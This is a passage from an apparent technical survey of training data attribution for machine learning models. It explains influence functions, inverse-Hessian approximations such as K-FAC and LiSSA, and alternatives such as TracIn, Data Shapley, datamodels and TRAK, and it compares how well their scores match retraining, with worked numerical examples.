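The factor $q$, by contrast, can differ greatly between training points. If the model is 99% sure of the correct label on an ordinary robin, $q$ is 0.01. If it gives only 20% to the label on a mislabelled thrush, $q$ is 0.8, so the thrush counts eighty times as much as an equally similar robin. This is why outliers and labelling errors so often appear among the most influential points. For the same reason, a textbook example of a class usually has very little influence, even though it might make an excellent prototype.

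The inverse Hessian has a less obvious effect: it can make a photograph harmful to another of the same class. Suppose embeddings have two entries that tend to rise together across the training set, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a test robin is at $(3, 1)$ and a training robin is at $(1, 3)$. The training robin harms the prediction for the test robin because $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$ is about $-5.6$, even though their plain similarity, $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 6$, suggests that it should help.

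We can see why by splitting each embedding into what its entries have in common and how they differ. The two robins' common parts have the same sign and contribute 8 to the similarity, while their differences have opposite signs and contribute $-2$. Many training photographs constrain the model in the common direction, where the curvature is 1.8, but few constrain it in the difference direction, where the curvature is 0.2. Dividing each contribution by its curvature gives $8/1.8 - 2/0.2 = -5.6$. Training on the training robin mainly makes the model rely more on the second entry and less on the first, but the test robin's first entry is larger than its second.

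Koh and Liang found that the inverse Hessian changes which training points are estimated to be harmful, using a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a similarity of at least zero, and without the inverse Hessian no 7 could be estimated to harm another 7. When they included it, many of the training images estimated to be harmful for a test 7 were also 7s.

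One experiment compared two classifiers of dogs and fish on a test image of a fish that both got right. The first, a support vector machine that used pixel distance, behaved much like a nearest-neighbour search. Nearby fish were mostly helpful, nearby dogs were mostly harmful, and distant images had almost no influence. The second trained only a final step on the embeddings of an existing network. For this classifier, both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

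### Computing the inverse Hessian's effect

In 1980 the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who helped develop these methods, demonstrated them on 24 data points and 10 parameters. The Hessian has 100 entries for 10 parameters, but 100 trillion for a network with 10 million weights. Storing that matrix would take about 400 terabytes, and inverting it would be harder still.

For one test photograph, the formula requires only the list of numbers $s = H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$, not the inverse itself. To score a training photograph, a program multiplies each entry of $s$ by the matching entry of that photograph's gradient and adds up the products. The hard part, computing $s$, happens once per test photograph, but the program still has to compute a gradient for every training photograph it scores.

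Finding $s$ relies on Hessian-vector products. For any list of numbers $v$, $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$. A program can calculate $Hv$ exactly in about the time it takes to calculate an ordinary gradient, without writing out $H$. Koh and Liang describe two methods that build $H^{-1}v$ from such products.

The *conjugate gradient* method finds $H^{-1}v$ by minimizing $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, which is lowest at $t = H^{-1}v$. It moves towards the minimum in steps, each chosen so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. With $p$ weights, it reaches the minimum exactly after $p$ steps and often gets close much sooner. But each step uses the whole training set, and the method works poorly with the noise that comes from using a random sample instead.

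*Stochastic estimation.* This method, often called LiSSA, extends a fact about ordinary numbers. If $a$ lies between 0 and 2, then $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, so for $a = 0.5$ the sum $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots$ approaches 2. For a suitably scaled Hessian, the program starts from $v$ and repeatedly calculates

$$v_j = v + (I - H)\, v_{j-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each step can use the Hessian of a single random training point, because the errors average out. On handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results by averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps, which together used fewer samples than the 55,000 training images.

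The sum converges slowly in flat directions. If $a = 0.01$, it converges to 100, but it is only at 63 after 100 terms and needs about 500 to reach 99. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping early mostly suppresses these flat directions, and that the scores get noticeably worse without them.

### Damping

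A neural network's training loss usually has directions with no curvature, so $H^{-1}$ does not exist. It may also have directions that curve downwards. The common remedy is to add a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small convolutional network.

With that value, the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 1 barely changes, from 1 to 0.99, but for a curvature of 0.001 it falls from 1,000 to 91. Damping therefore changes the estimate most in the flat directions that Wang and colleagues found important. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out that damping amounts to adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$ to the loss. A damped estimate describes a model that adjusts to the removal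 of the training point while staying close to its present weights, which ordinary retraining does not require.

There is no single correct $\lambda$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) sets $\lambda$ equal to the weight decay, a penalty on large weights used to train many networks, so that the Hessian matches the loss the network minimised. Another option is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions whose curvature is below some threshold.

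### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Iterative methods have to start again for each test photograph. The alternative is to replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that a program can invert once and reuse. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) break the usual approximation into stages.

The first stage replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the loss's curvature with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights. For the usual losses, this matrix has no directions of negative curvature, and it is close to the Hessian when the network fits its training data well. The second stage ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer.

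A block can still be enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, shrinks it by using the structure of a layer. The gradient for the weight between input $i$ and output $j$ is $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the input's value and $s_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The curvature linking two such weights is an average over the data, which K-FAC splits in two:

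$$\overline{a_i a_k\, s_j s_l} \;\approx\; \overline{a_i a_k} \;\cdot\; \overline{s_j s_l}.$$

The program draws the labels for this calculation at random from the model's predicted probabilities. It has to store and invert only two matrices of a million entries each, one for inputs and one for outputs.

The split is exact if the inputs and the output gradients are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Suppose $a$ and $s$ are both 0 for half of the images and both 2 for the rest. The average of $a^2 s^2$ is 8, while the average of $a^2$ times the average of $s^2$ is $2 \times 2 = 4$, so K-FAC's estimate is half the true curvature. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, measures the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions from the data, which would give 8 here, but it cannot correct the directions themselves.

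Hong and colleagues tested each stage of approximation on a small network that classified images of digits, comparing the scores with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix generally did best, followed in order by the version that treats layers separately, EK-FAC, and K-FAC. Which stage reduced quality most depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 passes through the data, the switch to Gauss–Newton caused 72% of the total drop in quality. After 1,000 passes it caused 5%, and ignoring the interactions between layers caused 47%.

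The ordering may not hold for other kinds of model. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in their language models and used plain K-FAC. Wang and colleagues start from the EK-FAC answer and refine it with the stochastic method, using EK-FAC to speed up progress in flat directions. This combination usually took fewer than 200 steps, while the stochastic method alone can need thousands. It helped most with a convolutional network, for which EK-FAC needs extra simplifications.

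### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the training loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum and upward curvature in every direction. This holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and therefore also when someone trains only the final step of a network on fixed embeddings, as in the comparison of dogs and fish. In that case, the scores leave out any effect a photograph had on the embeddings. A full neural network has many minima. Retraining it from a new random start may lead to a different one, but an influence function can only describe what happens near the network's current weights.

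The second assumption is that training has converged, since the derivation sets the gradient to zero. Training stops earlier for most networks, often deliberately. Retraining without a photograph then changes the weights partly because the photograph is missing and partly because the network trains for longer. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance, and argue that an influence function may be more useful than retraining to the extent that it leaves this effect out. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum the extra training adds about the same shift to the weights whichever photograph is removed, so it need not change the ranking of the photographs.

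The loss must also have informative second derivatives. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. Its second derivative is zero on both lines, however close a training point is to the corner. Koh and Liang's influence estimates with this loss were far too large, but became accurate when they rounded off the corner slightly for the influence calculation only.

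Finally, the change must be small. The mean of four numbers satisfies every other assumption, but the estimate is still wrong. The error is worse for groups of points, because the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. That sum gives a shift in the mean from 4 to 2.75 when both 3 and 10 are removed. The mean actually moves to 1.5, twice as far, because removing the two points also halves the resistance.

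## Other ways of scoring training points

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is how a trained model would change if one training point were removed. Other methods score a training point by its contribution to a class score, by how the model changed when training used the point, or by its average effect across many models. These methods avoid some of the assumptions behind influence functions, but most of them measure something other than the leave-one-out effect.

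### Dividing a class score among the training points

A random forest's prediction is exactly a weighted sum of training labels. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive a similar sum for neural networks. Suppose the last layer multiplies the embedding $h(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get the class scores $s(x)$, and training adds a penalty of $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ to the average loss. Where the total gradient is zero, the penalty's pull on $W$ exactly balances the pull of the training points, which gives

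$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,\langle h(x_i), h(x) \rangle, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial \ell(z_i)}{\partial s(x_i)}.$$

Each training point contributes its similarity to the new case times a weight $\alpha_i$, which has one entry per class. With the usual loss, the entry for "robin" is proportional to $y - p$, where $y$ is 1 for photographs labelled "robin" and 0 for the rest, and $p$ is the model's probability of "robin". Points that the model fits badly therefore get the largest weights, as in the influence function for logistic regression, but this formula has no inverse Hessian.

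If the model gives a correctly labelled wood thrush a 30% probability of "robin", that training photograph gets −0.3, so it lowers the robin score of photographs that resemble it. Yeh and colleagues call such points inhibitory. In a dataset of animal photographs, their classifier mistook 12 of 181 test antelopes for deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. They showed antelopes next to larger animals, and their labels named only the larger animal, such as "zebra" or "elephant".

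On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method took about 7 seconds to prepare the last layer and then 0.1 seconds per test image. Influence functions took 267 seconds per image.

Most existing networks do not meet the conditions on the penalty and the gradient, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original network's probabilities. The refitted outputs were almost identical to the originals on CIFAR-10. But refitting replaces $y$ in the formula with the original network's probability, so the weight no longer depends directly on the label. A mislabelled photograph gets almost no weight if the old and new layers give it the same probabilities.

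The sum also covers only the last layer, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, so it leaves out a photograph's effect on the embeddings. Subtracting one point's term doesn't predict the score after retraining without that point, because removing it changes the weights of the others.

### Crediting the steps that used a point

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the loss on a test case during training. If each training step uses one item, and $\theta_t$ are the weights before step $t$, the ideal score of training point $z$ is

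$$\sum_{t:\; z \text{ used at step } t} \big[\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{t+1})\big].$$

TracIn keeps the training set fixed and measures how the test loss changes during training. Each change in the loss comes from one training step, so the scores of all training points add up to the total fall in the test loss. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts this approach with earlier methods, which define influence by changes to the training set.

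The ideal score requires the test case to be available during training. For a small step of size $\eta$, however, the fall in the loss is close to $\eta$ times the product of two gradients, one on the test case and one on the training point. The practical version adds up these products over $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla \ell(z, \theta_{t_i}).$$

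TracIn needs only one training run and no Hessian. Garima and colleagues applied it to a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. They used three checkpoints and only the last layer's gradients.

The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and note that checkpoints saved after training has converged add little because the gradients are tiny. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. As with influence functions, training points that the model misclassifies score highly for many unrelated test cases, so Garima and colleagues removed them from the examples they displayed.

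The ideal score can differ between identical training points, depending on the order in which they are used. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, starting weight 0 and step size $\tfrac12$. The training set is two copies of the number 4, and the test value is also 4. The first step moves $\theta$ to 2 and cuts the test loss from 8 to 2, so the first copy scores 6. The second step moves $\theta$ to 3 and cuts the loss to 0.5, so the second copy scores 1.5. The checkpoint version does not depend on the order and gives both copies the same score.

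If the model trained to convergence, each copy's leave-one-out effect would be zero, because $\theta$ would reach 4 with one copy or two. Garima and colleagues regard this as a defect of leave-one-out, because the two copies together do have an effect.

### Following a change to the end of training

TracIn measures a step's immediate benefit, but later steps might have achieved some of the same benefit if that step had been left out. In the example, leaving out either the first or the second step would give a final weight of 2 instead of 3, so the two steps matter equally to the finished model, even though their ideal TracIn scores are 6 and 1.5.

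Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of a missing step through the rest of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the estimated rise in test loss if training had left out $z$ at step $k$ of $T$:

$$\eta_k\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla \ell(z, \theta_k),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the items used at step $t$. In the example $H_t$ is 1, so the second step halves the change made by the first. The formula then gives both points a score of 1. The true rise is 1.5, and the gap comes from treating the loss as a straight line.

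Unlike an influence function, this calculation does not assume that training has converged. The two results differ most in flat directions, where the loss has little curvature. For a curvature of 0.01, an influence function multiplies the gradient by 100. If a point's gradient stays constant over 100 steps of size 0.1, its accumulated effect on the weights is only about 9.5 times the gradient, because training stops before the weights can move further.

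A full training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, so calculating the product takes a lot of computation. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the curvature and gradients keep the same statistical behaviour within each one. The long product then reduces to a power of one matrix per segment. The result still accounts for changes in the step size and for when training used a point, but it will be wrong if the curvature changes a lot within a segment.

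*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids that approximation. It treats the whole training run as one function. The inputs are the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the training points in the loss, and the output is, for instance, the loss on one test photograph. It then calculates the exact derivative of this function with respect to each weight, with every $w_i$ at 1. The calculation starts from the gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it restores the network's state and the training points used, records how their weights affected the step, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. It stores only a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

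One backward pass gives a score for every training point. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that adding up the scores of the removed points also gives a prediction for any subset of the training data. But each new test photograph requires another pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in a point's weight must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. The derivative is exact, but the prediction it gives is linear and becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

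Most methods that follow the training path assume that each step moves against the gradient. Deng and colleagues point out that most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each weight's step. A version of the formula that tracks those averages matched the results of retraining better in all four of their settings. It was still less accurate with larger steps and for points used long before training ended.

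### Averaging over many possible training sets

Data Shapley addresses the problem of copies by asking what a point adds to training sets of every size. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, borrow the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint reward among players. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on subset $S$ of the training data $D$. The value of point $i$ is

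$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

This is the same as adding the points one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much performance rises when $i$ is added.

In a small example with three training photographs, A and B are identical pictures of a robin, and C is a picture of a wood thrush. A classifier is right 50% of the time if it has had no training or has seen only one species, and 90% of the time if it has seen C and at least one robin. The photographs can be added in six orders, and each one's value is its average gain in accuracy over those orders. A raises accuracy only in the order C, A, B, so its value is $40/6$, or about 6.7 percentage points, and B's is the same. C raises accuracy in the four orders where it does not come first, so its value is about 26.7 points. The three values add up to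 the total gain of 40 points. Leave-one-out gives A and B values of zero, even though removing both would lower accuracy by 40 points.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for the formula from three fairness conditions. A point that never changes performance gets zero, two points that always contribute equally get equal values, and if the performance measure is a sum of several measures, a point's value is the sum of its values under each. These conditions do not quite determine the formula up to a constant factor, as Ghorbani and Zou claim they do, because a plain average of $V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)$ over all subsets also meets them. In the example, this average would give 10, 10 and 30, which sum to 50 instead of the total gain. Requiring the values to sum to the total gain rules it out.

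With $n$ points there are $2^n$ subsets, and each requires a training run. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the points. For each order, they add points one at a time and retrain after each. They stop when the model performs nearly as well as one trained on the full set, and give the remaining points a score of zero. This can still take hundreds of training runs per order. Their experiments mostly used small datasets and simple models, such as logistic regression on 1,000 patients. They also calculated values for 22 health centres instead of thousands of individual patients, which leaves far fewer subsets.

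The values apply to one fixed dataset, so the same photograph could be worth much less in a collection with more robins. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this a fundamental limitation and studies a version that averages over datasets drawn from the same source.

### Predicting the output from the list of points present

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the effect of training data as something to learn from examples. They train many networks on random subsets and record each network's output on one test photograph. The output is the margin, meaning the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training points were present:

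$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a list with a 1 for each point in the $j$-th subset and a 0 for every other point, and $f(S_j)$ is the margin after training on that subset. The penalty sets many of the weights to zero, on the assumption that one prediction depends on relatively few training points. The formula usually also includes a constant term.

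Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the three photographs is included, and the output is accuracy. Without the penalty, the best fit gives A and B a weight of 10 and C a weight of 30, the same as the plain average over subsets. The formula therefore predicts that removing one robin from the full set lowers accuracy by 10 points, when it actually does not change it. The prediction is wrong because a linear formula cannot represent that either robin can replace the other.

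For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. Training each network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 59 days in total. The same networks can be used for every test image, so explaining 10,000 images takes little more computing than explaining one. They found that for half the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen with these scores was enough to make the classifier misclassify that image.

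*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) aims for similar results with far fewer networks. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final weights. This approximation is a logistic regression whose input for each photograph is the gradient of the network's output, so a simple formula can estimate leave-one-out effects. For classifiers with several classes, the output is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.

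TRAK multiplies each gradient, which may have 10 million entries, by a random matrix to get a much shorter list $\phi$, which approximately preserves the products between gradients. The score of training point $i$ for test case $z$ is then

$$\phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ contains the shortened gradients of all the training points. The middle matrix does the job of the inverse Hessian, and $1 - p_i$ gives more weight to points that the model fits badly. TRAK averages the two parts of the formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset, and finally reduces all scores towards zero so that the smallest disappear. Park and colleagues report results comparable to those of datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

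*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the errors from these steps mathematically. The straight-line approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential points from uninfluential ones. Shortening the gradients too much can hide the influential points. The leave-one-out formula adds negligible error. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training points, but most neural networks have more.

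### Cost and access

| Method | What it estimates | Training needed | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Final model: a point's share of a class score | None, apart from refitting the last layer | Last-layer embeddings and outputs |
| TracIn | Training path: the fall in loss at steps that used the point | One run | Checkpoints, step sizes and gradients |
| SOURCE | Training path: the effect on the final model of giving the point less weight | One run | Checkpoints, step sizes, gradients and curvature |
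| MAGIC | Training path: the same effect for one exact run | Three to five times the cost of one run, per test case | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly |
| Data Shapley | Average over training sets of all sizes | Often thousands of runs or more | The training procedure and a performance score |
| Datamodels | Average over runs on random subsets | 300,000 runs for CIFAR-10 | The training procedure and the outputs |
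| TRAK | Average over runs, from a local approximation | A handful of runs | Weights and gradients of each network |

Representer points, TracIn and TRAK are practical for ordinary image classifiers. Garima and colleagues ran TracIn on ImageNet, and Park and colleagues ran TRAK on it. Datamodels are practical only when training takes seconds. If one training run took an hour, 300,000 runs would take 34 years on a single processor. Data Shapley is similarly limited to small models, a quickly trained final layer, or a few large groups of data.

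MAGIC suits someone who wants to study a few predictions closely. It took 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 test image, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods need little extra time for each additional image, so they become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 images. Someone who has only the final weights and the training data can use representer points, an influence function or a single-network version of TRAK. The other methods require checkpoints or new training runs.

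### Why correct methods can name different points

Suppose we add a fourth photograph, D, to the earlier three, and it raises accuracy by 2 percentage points regardless of which others are present. The exact scores, with no penalty in the datamodel, are as follows.

| Photograph | Leave-one-out | Data Shapley | Datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (robin) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 |
| B (copy of A) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 |
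| C (thrush) | 40 | 26.7 | 30 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Leave-one-out ranks D as the second most important photograph, while Data Shapley and datamodels rank A or B second. They differ because leave-one-out only compares the full training set with one that lacks a single photograph, whereas the other two methods also count training sets in which that photograph's copy is missing. Leave-one-out is the comparison needed for deciding whether to delete one photograph, but its score of zero for A would mislead someone asking which photographs the model learned about robins from.

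Methods also differ in whether their scores describe one network or an average over many. Datamodels and TRAK average over random starting weights and data order, so their scores describe what a newly trained network would typically do. MAGIC keeps both fixed, so its scores describe how one particular network would have turned out with different training data. A photograph could matter a great deal in that run and very little on average. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would estimate the typical effect, but the scores for a single network can't be recovered from an average.

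Even closely related outputs can rank training points differently. In the experiments of Li and colleagues on images of clothing, a soft margin, which compares the correct class with all the others together, gave exactly the same ranking as the loss. The margin over the strongest competing class, which datamodels use, gave a significantly different ranking. Removing a point also gave a different ranking from giving it extra weight, even with exact calculations. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a method's accuracy only against a reference that measures the same quantity. If two methods measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is inaccurate.

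## How well influence scores match retraining

The direct way to check an influence score is to remove training points, retrain, and see whether the model changes as predicted. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers can do this only for a sample of points or subsets, and the results depend heavily on which sample they choose.

### Three retraining tests

In a leave-one-out test, researchers remove one training point at a time, retrain the model, and correlate the actual changes in a test loss with the predicted ones. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Both run from −1 to 1, but they can differ a lot. Suppose the predicted changes for four points are 10, 3, 2 and 1, and the actual changes are 20, 1, 2 and 3. The Pearson correlation is 0.96 because one large effect dominates it, but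 the Spearman correlation is only 0.2. Halving every prediction would change neither correlation, so a method can underestimate every effect and still have a high correlation.

A second test uses random subsets of the training data. For each subset $S_j$, researchers train a model and record its output $f(S_j)$ on a test case. If $\tau_i$ is the score of training point $i$, the prediction for that subset is

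$$\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i.$$

The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation, across random subsets of the training data, between the outputs predicted from influence scores and the actual outputs of models retrained on those subsets. Park and colleagues used it to evaluate TRAK, and Hong and colleagues also used random halves of the data to compare Hessian approximations. Leaving out half the data changes a model far more than leaving out one photograph, so the effect is easier to measure.

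However, even exact leave-one-out effects can do badly on this test. In the earlier example with two identical robins (A and B), a thrush (C) and a fourth photograph (D), the effects were 0, 0, 40 and 2. Summing them gives 42 for C and D and 40 for A and C, so a model trained on C and D should be the more accurate. In fact, its accuracy is 52%, while the model trained on A and C reaches 90%.

Researchers can also remove the highest-ranked points together, retrain, and compare the change with the effect of removing random points. Ilyas and colleagues used a removal test for datamodels. A large change is good evidence that the removed points mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that each point's score is right or that the method found the most influential group.

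### Close agreement in simple models

Koh and Liang first tested logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model with each of these removed in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Logistic regression meets the conditions assumed in deriving influence functions, so the result mainly confirms that removing one image in 55,000 is a small enough change for the estimates to be accurate.

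Their harder test used a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of the digits. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 cut the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was still 0.86.

Two choices probably made the estimates match retraining more closely. Koh and Liang tested the images with the largest estimates, whose effects are easiest to detect. After removing an image, they also continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random weights.

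### Fragility in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested when this agreement fails. They first trained networks to classify iris flowers, keeping them small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, the penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, and it was lower in deeper networks. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little further difference, so most of the error came from elsewhere.

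They then tried standard image classifiers, again continuing from the trained weights. The table gives the Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss, over the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
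| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small network and ResNet-50 differ clearly on digits, but the smaller differences could be due to chance. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, and two unrelated lists of 40 numbers can have a correlation as far from zero as 0.3. Weight decay did not help consistently, since VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10.

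The correlations depended as much on the choice of images as on the network. For the small network, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues tested training images at the 30th percentile of estimated influence instead of the most influential ones. A good correlation among the top images is therefore weak evidence that the full ranking is accurate, though this may not matter to a user who sees only the top few.

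In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear. They re-examined the experiments, including the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

### The proximal Bregman account

Bae and colleagues offer the main defence of influence functions, arguing that in a neural network the formula gives a good estimate of a different quantity from the effect of retraining. They arrive at this quantity by changing the retraining procedure one step at a time.

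1. Start from random weights and train without the photograph. This is ordinary leave-one-out retraining, or a cold start.
2. Start from the trained weights instead. This is a warm start, and it tends to end at a minimum near those weights.
3. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Damping the Hessian has this effect.
4. Replace the training labels with the network's current predictions, so that further training has nothing left to improve except in response to the removal.

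The result of the fourth step is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(s(x_i,\theta),\, s(x_i,\hat\theta)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $s(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's output for training item $x_i$ and $\hat\theta$ are its current weights. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set, the second rewards a higher loss on the removed photograph $z$, and the third penalises changes to the weights. In plain terms, the PBRF describes how the network would change if it unlearned one photograph while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

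The "Bregman" part measures how much predictions change. $D_i(u,v)$ is the loss at the new output $u$, minus the value at $u$ of a straight-line extension of the loss from the current output $v$. For half squared error this is $\tfrac12(u-v)^2$, which does not depend on the label. With the usual classification loss, if the model gives a photograph labelled "robin" a 0.70 probability of being a robin, the target for "robin" becomes 0.70 instead of 1.

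Suppose training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped when $\theta$ was 3, before it reached the mean of 4. Removing the 10 and training to convergence gives 2, a fall of 1. But training to convergence on all four numbers would have raised $\theta$ by 1, so the removal accounts for a fall of 2. The PBRF leaves out the extra training. With no damping, it gives a fall of 2.33, and the influence function estimates 1.75. If training had converged, the PBRF and retraining would both have given a fall of exactly 2.

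Bae and colleagues measured the gaps in real networks by retraining each network 20 times, leaving out a different random training example each time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and three references, for networks trained on a tenth of the handwritten digits.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
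| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates are essentially uncorrelated with the results of cold-start retraining. These correlations are lower than those Koh and Liang or Basu and colleagues reported, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones. The estimates agree much better with the PBRF, though LeNet's 0.52 is well below its Pearson correlation of 0.93.

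Across tasks, steps 2 to 4 were the main source of disagreement with retraining. For most networks, the errors from linearizing the PBRF and approximating the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller. In logistic regression, every gap was small. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between network depth and the match with retraining, but both groups agree that weight decay improves the match.

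They conclude that influence functions are not fragile, and that the PBRF can replace retraining for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples. But the high correlations are partly by design, because the damped formula is a first-order approximation to the PBRF. They are evidence that the approximation is good, but not that deleting a photograph and retraining would have the predicted effect. The cold-start result is the relevant one for someone who plans to delete the mislabelled thrush and train a new classifier from scratch.

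The account has nonetheless become standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates with the PBRF instead of with retraining. High accuracy against the PBRF does not establish whether a method predicts the effects of retraining.

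### When retraining is too noisy to be a reference

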